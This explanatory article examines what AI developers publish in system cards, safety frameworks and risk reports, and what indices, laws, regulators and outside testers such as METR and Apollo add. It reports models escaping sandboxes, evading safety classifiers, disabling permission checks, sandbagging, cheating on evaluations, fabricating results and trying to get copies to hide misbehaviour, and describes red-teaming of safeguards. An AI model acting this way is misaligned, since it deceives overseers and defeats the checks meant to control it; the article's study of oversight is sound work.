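# What outside questioning of AI developers adds to their published safety documents

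## What do AI developers publish about safety, and who asks for more?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the harm those models could do and the precautions the companies take. A system card, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report is an argument about how much risk comes from the company's models or from its own use of them.

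The company writes all of these documents about itself. It also holds a lot of non-public information, such as logs, training details and internal test results, and decides how much of it to publish. Testers, investigators, journalists, lawmakers, regulators and courts ask for some of what it leaves out. Readers can judge what those questions add only if they know what the company had already published.

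### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a fairly typical example. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users. The card is more than 200 pages long. About 30 pages cover catastrophic risk, 14 cover cyber capabilities, and 18 cover matters such as harmful requests, child safety and political bias. The longest part, at 49 pages, covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another 27 pages cover the model's possible welfare, and 40 cover its general capabilities, mostly benchmark scores. The training data and process take up less than a page.

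The pages on biology show how Anthropic judges test results against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic also sets marks for individual tests. The mark was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Experts also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, the grade for saving an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities and that the model fell short of CB-2, a judgment it holds "with some uncertainty". Outsiders took part at several points, but Anthropic ran most of the card's tests in-house, chose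 the thresholds and drew the conclusion.

Other developers organise their safety documents differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has a long chapter on monitorability (how well an overseer can spot misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private tester. Google publishes a model card and a separate safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, part of a blog that reviews these documents at length, counted 14 pages in the card and 217 in the report. He complained that the report often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

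### Frameworks and risk reports

Anthropic works under two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary commitment on catastrophic risks, and its Frontier Compliance Framework documents how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) follows that framework in assessing biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with separate tests for the "High" and "Critical" levels. To find out whether a company kept its framework's promises for a given model, readers have to consult that model's system card.

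Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release but a risk report only from time to time, and each report covers all its models. The August 2026 report describes the company's models and conduct as of 15 July, and its public version is redacted. Later cards record what each new model changes, so the documents are hard to understand separately. In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it referred readers to the August report for the discussion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, repeats the rating and refers to the same report. Sometimes the report is published after the card. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a separate report on sabotage risk followed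 on 10 February, at least four days after the card.

### What the law requires

Developers began to publish these documents voluntarily. California made part of the practice compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) set out, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. It concerns models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, by ZwillGen's account. Latham & Watkins list the main duties:

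- publish a framework and keep it current, including the rules for the company's internal use of its models;
- publish transparency reports on a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and mitigations;
- send the state regular summaries of internal assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

The state's Attorney General can enforce the law with civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The framework and the core of the system card are therefore now legally required for the developers it covers. A comprehensive public risk report is still voluntary, since the regular summaries go to officials. The law also doesn't require the 27 pages on model welfare.

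SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

Much about California's law was still undecided in late 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. According to the report, California has yet to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident information. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)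 compares with California's. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and widen incident reporting. He had already signed two bills on outside checking, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors.

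In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chairs call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website; a company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. Signatories give their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may never see a thorough safety document written under these rules. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code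 of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

### What tends to stay out

The clearest gap is internal use before release, because developers publish a card only when they release the model to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes a research stage, an internal stage in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. The model has usually been through the first two stages before anyone outside reads the card. Both OpenAI cards from this autumn have a section on internal deployment, which is progress, though the section in the September card is no more than a page long. If a company holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, there is no release to prompt a card.

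Abandoned tests are harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic said in its September card that it plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in biology. It also said that it may skip costly studies for models that do not advance the frontier. Readers know about both only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. If a team tries a test, dislikes it and drops it before anyone drafts the card, outsiders have no way of knowing.

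The developer decides what counts as an incident and how serious it was. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it, and rated the incident low severity. Through its own monitoring, the company also found the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card's summary gives that percentage but not the number of cases.

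Disagreement among staff hardly appears in Anthropic's safety document. Anthropic states its conclusions as "we", and the contents list has an entry for Claude's own review of the alignment assessment but none for dissent by employees. Anthropic did print disagreement among outside experts, with two chemists rating the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third giving it 0. An employee who objects may have to raise the objection elsewhere, and California's protection for doing so is weaker than it first appeared. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of staff who qualify as whistleblowers.

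### Who asks for more

Some questioners are uninvited, while others work with the developer's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

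| Questioner | What they can ask for | What they can do if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Index makers, who score developers on transparency or safety | Answers to a standard questionnaire; public documents | Lower the score and publish it |
| Evaluators and red-teamers, who test models or attack them to find weaknesses | Early access to a model, versions without safeguards, sometimes internal data and staff | Test the public version, or state that access fell short, if their contract allows it |
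| Incident investigators | Logs, the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and interviews about one event | Withdraw, or publish with the gaps marked; they have no power to compel unless a public authority lends it |
| Journalists | Comment, interviews, documents from present and former staff | Report the refusal and look for another source |
| Lawmakers | Written answers, testimony, documents | Publicise the refusal; issue a subpoena where a committee has that power; change the law |
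| Regulators | Whatever filings and records their statute covers | Open an investigation; seek or impose penalties |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony that bear on a case | Order disclosure and punish those who disobey |

Legal powers can compel disclosure, but only within narrow limits. For example, a judge can force a company to hand over a document only if someone has sued and the document is relevant to the dispute. An evaluator with no legal power may see far more of the model than a court would.

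### Five results of a question

Comparing such different questioners requires a common way to sort what they get. The categories below are this reference's own. The examples concern an invented company, Calder, whose system card states that its model escaped from a sandbox twice during testing.

- *New fact:* a safety-relevant statement that was in no public document before. Calder tells a senator that 400 employees used the model for six weeks before the safety tests ended.
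- *Correction:* a finding that contradicts or materially changes what the developer had published. An investigator reads Calder's logs and counts nine escapes.
- *Confirmation:* independent evidence that a published claim is true. The investigator reads the logs and counts two.
- *Repetition:* an answer that restates published material with no new evidence. Calder tells a reporter that there were two escapes and sends a link to the card.
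- *Non-answer:* a refusal, a deflection or silence. Calder replies that it takes safety very seriously.

New information is not always reliable. The senator's only evidence for the 400 employees is Calder's own statement. The investigator who counted two escapes added no new claim but gave readers a better reason to believe the card. One reply can also fall under several headings, as when a company repeats its published figure, adds a detail and ignores the rest of the question.

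Sorting an answer this way means checking it against everything public before the date of the question, including every developer document in the version then online and anything testers, reporters and courts had released. A statement that looks new to someone who has read only the system card may already be in the risk report. A statement deep in a 217-page annex counts as public even if nobody has discussed it, but one in a confidential filing with a regulator does not.

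Developers edit these documents after release, so an answer should be compared with the version that was public when the question was asked. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and had corrected figures and text two days later. Some edits change substantive claims. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that the only data it had used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, was the public training set. The changelog for 24 November 2025 withdraws this claim: the training data had also included the public test set, though the reported scores came from a separate set that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anyone who got Anthropic to admit this before the edit would have obtained a correction, but by 25 November the same answer would have repeated what was already published. Similarly,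 if a developer publishes a fact the day after a reporter extracts it, the reporter's finding still counts as new because it was unpublished when she asked.

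## How much do questionnaires and public scorecards bring out?

Several organisations score AI developers on how open or careful they are. They read what the companies publish, and some also send the companies a questionnaire and let them contest their scores. This costs little and requires no access to models or offices, but companies are free to ignore it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, comes closer than any other scorecard to measuring what a questionnaire brings out. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that developers adapt for many products. The researchers first scored companies on public information alone. A few months later they asked the companies directly and noted which answers had not been public before.

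### The starting point in 2023

The first edition came out in October 2023 and covered ten developers. The researchers drew up a list of 100 indicators, each a piece of information about a model or how it was made, and gave a company one point for each item it disclosed. Thirty-two concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, such as what the company pays the people who prepare its training data. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 35 concern its distribution and use.

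Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that the team gathered the evidence for this edition by searching the internet. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 85% of the 1,000 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100, and the highest was 54.

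That average estimates what a diligent outsider could find in public. It is probably a little low, because searchers miss things. For the 2025 edition, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own searchers for six companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent found relevant information the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed things the people had found on an average of eight. A company that seems to reveal something to a questioner may therefore only be pointing to an already public page that nobody had noticed.

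### What the companies added in 2024

For the second edition, the team kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each, but asked the companies to supply the evidence. It contacted 19 developers, and 14 agreed to write a report covering every indicator. The five that did not agree were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI.

The companies filed their reports in February 2024, and the researchers scored them in March. In April the researchers sent the companies their scores, and the two sides discussed them by email and video call for several weeks. A company that disliked a score could argue that its answer was good enough or disclose more to earn the point. Each company then checked its final report and approved its release.

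The average score was 58. Each company disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before the process began, or 233 items altogether. Some of this information appeared directly in the published reports, and some in the companies' own documents. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, issued its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the exchange.

New information raised the average score by 14.2 points, but roughly one item in seven fell short of the standard and earned no point. Several companies, for instance, said that their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage but did not give the wages. When asked about the people whose writing went into its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most internet users are wealthy, younger and male and live in industrialised countries. This described internet users in general, and the researchers gave no point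 for it.

The scoring could also be generous. The researchers usually rounded half-points up, and they gave a point to a company that explicitly said it did not share the information. They were checking whether a company had disclosed something, so a point is not evidence that the disclosure is true.

The largest share of the new information concerned data labour, the work of writing, labelling or rating training material. In much of it, companies clarified that they had used no outside data labour. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said it employed all its data workers directly, in Germany and under German labour law.

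Computing power and usage policies each made up more than a tenth of the 233 items. Six companies gave new information about how much computing power their model had needed, and four about its energy use. Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. On usage policies, Amazon explained how it looks for abuse of its Bedrock service and when it may suspend a customer.

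Not all of the 233 items count as new facts in the sense defined earlier, because only some bear on safety. Items on energy use and data workers' wages, for example, concern the climate and labor conditions. Some of the computing figures are indirectly useful. Writer put its training run at 8.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a reader can tell that the law does not cover that model. Information about how a company enforces its usage policy is more directly relevant, because it shows what happens when someone tries to misuse the model.

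The companies tended to give the least demanding information about risk. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five disclosed an evaluation of unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four disclosed an evaluation of deliberate misuse. These totals include information that was already public. Between the two editions, the companies improved by an average of 1.6 indicators each on risk, but by more on computing power (2.4) and data labour (2.3).

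The request also got almost nothing on some subjects. Scores for access to training data fell from 20% to 7% of the available points. No company earned a point for disclosing which market sectors or how many people its model affected, or for providing usage reports or a geographical breakdown of use. Aleph Alpha said it withheld its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

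### How much of the rise came from asking

The average rose by 21 points between the two editions, and 14.2 of those points came from new information that the questionnaire brought out. Without that information, the average would have been about 44, seven points above the 2023 figure. Those seven points came from material that was already public when the process began. The companies had presumably published some of it since the first edition, and the researchers had probably overlooked some of it the first time.

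The change of method could have raised or lowered scores. Each company now chose which of its models the team scored, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that a company might have picked its most transparent one. But a company now got no point for a relevant public document it failed to mention, whereas in 2023 the researchers had sometimes found such documents themselves and given credit the company did not expect.

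Cohere and Inflection dropped out between the two editions, and six companies joined. This made little difference to the average, since the eight developers in both editions improved by 19 points, nearly as much as the overall average did.

Those eight developers' gains varied widely. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, the partnership behind the StarCoder model gained 32 and Amazon gained 29, while OpenAI gained one. The contrast between AI21 Labs and OpenAI is the most informative, because the researchers scored each company on the same model in both years (Jurassic-2 for AI21 Labs and GPT-4 for OpenAI). AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, and roughly half of its final points came from new information. OpenAI started higher, at 48, but still had 52 indicators left to satisfy.

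OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an earlier tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not reliably detect text from GPT-4. This was a useful admission about a safeguard, but it was little to learn from months of correspondence. The same request produced a first model card at one company and a single clarification at another, so the average of 16.6 is a poor predictor of what any particular company will do.

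Another possible explanation for the rise is that the poor scores of 2023 embarrassed companies into publishing more. Bommasani and colleagues looked for such an effect by analogy with Raji and Buolamwini's audit of face-recognition systems. Raji and Buolamwini found that three companies whose systems had appeared in an earlier study had since reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two companies new to the audit still had large gaps.

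The transparency index shows almost no such difference. The six newcomers of 2024 averaged 57.5 points, about one point less than the eight companies the team had scored before. This suggests the request for a report did more than the earlier ranking. The comparison is rough, though, because four of the six newcomers let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers who do that tend to score higher.

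Even the 14.2 points may overstate the questionnaire's effect. Some developers told the researchers that they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were, and those companies might have published part of the material anyway. The average also covers only the 14 developers that agreed to answer, and the five that did not take part would probably have lowered it.

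### Fewer answers in 2025

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index listed by its host, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is from December 2025. The team contacted 23 companies for it, and only seven agreed to write a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had done so the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the share of companies that agreed at 30%, down from 74%.

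Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, and seven others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One of the seven told the researchers it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

The researchers didn't want to leave out important companies, so they wrote reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI themselves, using public sources. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own in 2024.

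| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Developers that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest score | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |

The average fell by about 17 points, to 40.69, but a company that disclosed the same things in both years could easily have lost points because the scoring had changed. The team had introduced 55 new indicators and reworked 36 others, often to make them stricter. A company could previously earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but the new rules required it to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. It also had to publish the code and the prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation.

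Evidence of a retreat is clearer when a company stops disclosing information it used to give out. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, one of the most forthcoming companies in the index, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2024 figures, which the company did not retract, were for Jurassic-2, while the 2025 report covered a newer model, Jamba 1.6. Each answer to a questionnaire covers one model at one time, so the questioner has to ask again about the next model.

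The 2025 edition offers one cleaner test of what correspondence adds. After the first round of scoring, the team sent draft reports to all 13 companies, including the six that had not written their own. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

The companies, models and indicators were the same before and after this round, so the changes that complicate comparisons between years don't apply. Part of the gain still came from companies pointing to material that was already public, and a small part came from the researchers making their scoring more consistent. New information therefore earned at most 9.71 points in this round.

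Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the rest, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the effort those companies put in. The gap may equally reflect who chose to take part, because a company that already publishes a lot has more reason to volunteer. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote their own reports, but they also sell mainly to businesses, whose buyers want to know what they are getting. Taking part also didn't guarantee a good score, as Anthropic got 46 on a report the researchers wrote for it, 11 points more than OpenAI got on the report it wrote itself.

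The clearest gain for safety in this edition concerned the theft of model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Most of the American companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their weights, but an earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made this promise had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. The two counts cover different groups of companies, so they do not show how many companies changed their practice.

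Companies still disclosed little publicly about most other safety topics. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from the model having seen the questions.

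The questionnaire was weakest on training data and other inputs to a model, where system cards are also weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three points or fewer on the index's 34 indicators for these inputs. IBM scored all 34, disclosing, for example, that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million to build.

IBM's answers show that a company can disclose such information and stay in business. However, Wan and colleagues observe that developers were most secretive about the models that used the most computing power, according to outside estimates. The fullest answers therefore tended to be about smaller models, which raise less concern about catastrophic risk.

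### Safety grades and unanswered surveys

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scores AI companies directly on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity). Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

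Seven outside experts gave the grades, which are averages of their judgements. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that they read model cards, research, benchmark results, policies and companies' answers to a survey. They did not inspect the companies' systems. They stopped taking evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or the system cards published in the autumn.

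Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not respond, which leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The table shows whether each company completed the survey and its overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The December scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

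| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Completed the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. As with the transparency index, their answers may have raised their scores, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. Answering can't have raised a score much on its own, since Z.ai completed the survey and finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, which did not. The institute raised the number of indicators from 35 to 37 between the two editions, so small changes in a company's score mean little.

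It is harder to say how much the survey added to the public record. Five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Cumming (2025), writing on behalf of the institute that runs the survey, claimed in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that they had provided "critical new information to the public".

Readers cannot tell from the safety survey's grades whether its questions brought out new information, because the reviewers combined the companies' answers with everything else they had read. Axios reports that most of the evidence came from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The transparency index team labelled each disclosure as new or already public, so anyone can count what its questions produced. To do the same for the safety survey, a reader would have to compare every answer with what the company had already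 published.

A scorecard can at least show which companies don't respond. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. After Mistral came last, AFP asked it to comment. The company replied that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify, but it gave no information about its safety practices.

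## What do outside testers learn about a model and its developer?

Outside testers test the model, by setting it tasks or attacking its safeguards, and question the company about how it trained the model and what it has seen the model do. They can prove a weakness without the company's help by getting past the safeguards. A reassuring result is harder to trust, because a model that has dangerous abilities may still do badly on a test of them if the tester used it clumsily or the model held back.

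### What attackers can find by themselves

Red-teamers often work through the same channels as customers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use. According to the GPT-5 system card, the group found several partial weaknesses but no attack that got good answers past every layer of protection. The one possible way it found past the whole monitoring system made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was fixing some of the weaknesses, would strengthen the system after release and had listed the rest as remaining risks.

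The attacks filled a gap in OpenAI's own testing. The company had reused the automated filters from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and reprinted the old results instead of testing the filters again.

OpenAI also hired 19 biologists to try to bypass the model's safeguards through the API. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible ways to do so. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information of practical use in making a biological weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked those three. The biologists had obtained the answers themselves, but readers had to take OpenAI's word that the monitor would have stopped them from reaching a user.

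### Why a test score needs the company's answers

Testers who measure a model's abilities depend much more on the company. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR put GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at an hour and a half.

Such a figure can be too high if the company trained the model on similar tasks. When METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, it expected that one popular coding benchmark closely resembled the model's training tasks, but only OpenAI was in a position to know. The figure can be too low if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers look for signs of sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. That works only if training hasn't taught the model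 to leave such plans out of this reasoning, and outsiders can't see the training.

METR ran an automated monitor over 789 test runs of GPT-5 and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when its staff read the reasoning themselves, they found that the model sometimes identified its situation as a test and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the exact task.

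Apollo Research had a similar problem when it tested GPT-5 for deception. The model acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's runs, down from 8% for o3. But it reasoned about the purpose of the tests so regularly that Apollo could not easily tell whether it was being honest or trying to pass.

METR sometimes evaluates models without any answers from their developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which took no part. METR could measure what those models did, but it had no statement from the companies about how they had trained them.

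### What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5

METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks. Besides testing the model, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", as METR's summer *Progress Report* (2025) calls it. OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR requested. Many of OpenAI's replies were attestations, which are formal statements that the outsider does not check. The system card gives summarised examples, set out below with the reason each one matters.

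| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information and did not otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise the score could be too low, and a clean chain of thought would prove little |
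| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The measured abilities fitted the trend for the amount of training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | Otherwise the model might fool checks that had worked on earlier models |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Otherwise OpenAI's staff might be getting far more out of the model than METR could |

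METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", in which a model gets the computers and money it needs to run on its own and avoids being shut down. Both conclusions depended heavily on the time horizon, so METR had to rely on OpenAI's statements that nothing had suppressed the model's abilities and that no known tool would greatly increase them.

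METR also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development. It based this partly on the model's chain of thought, so OpenAI's statement about training pressure mattered most here. METR expected all these conclusions to hold after one more modest improvement in the model. That forecast was more plausible if abilities had been rising in step with training compute, as OpenAI said they had.

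Besides the attestations, METR relied on its belief that a model would need an unlikely leap in ability to fake these results without anyone noticing. But METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had reached in earlier pre-release evaluations.

The public got less information than METR did. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later said that the published report left out further details and the checklist's specific wording, and that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. The published examples also include no specific statement about whether OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks like METR's.

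Even a summarised attestation gives outsiders a claim they can hold a company to. OpenAI had already committed in general terms to keeping its models' reasoning monitorable, but its reply to METR was about the training of one particular model. A former employee or an internal document could later show that reply to be false.

### The same questions three months later

METR repeated the exercise in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It sent its questions on 5 November and had answers to the most critical ones five days later. METR wrote that it had assumed the answers were true and had not independently verified them.

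OpenAI now also attested that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that it did not let the model carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight. No test of the model could have established these claims, because they concern how the company uses it internally.

In August, OpenAI answered that it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. In November, it said instead that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which leaves open whether any existed.

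To estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later, METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI could have had an equally capable model in-house. It assumed 60 days. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in its estimate. The public table records only that OpenAI shared information related to METR's assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

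### Outside results inside the company's own card

Outside testers contributed to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which includes results that METR and Apollo produced. Much of what outsiders found about the model appeared in that card.

Some outside results mainly confirm the company's own. OpenAI found that GPT-5's main reasoning model could not complete any of its simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Pattern Labs, a security company, ran separate tests in which the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, eight of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. Although the tests differed, both organisations found that the model fell well short of carrying out a serious attack alone, which gives readers more reason to believe it than OpenAI's result would by itself.

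### When the test gives no usable score

METR had more trouble testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. It used a set of 228 software tasks, which it had expanded from 170 in January. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). On some tasks, Sol exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the problem as intended. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026).

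The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is an argument for each rule. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so its run looks like a failure. But if the model could have done the task honestly, counting the run as a failure understates its ability. Leaving the runs out avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

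The choice changes how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than twenty times as long.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the same day as METR's summary. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results. METR therefore confirmed a problem that OpenAI had also disclosed. METR also compared the model's rate of cheating with that of other models and showed how badly cheating could distort a measurement of ability.

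Without a reliable score, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It also believed that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found while monitoring its own use of its models, including some in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR could not have learned any of this from its software tasks.

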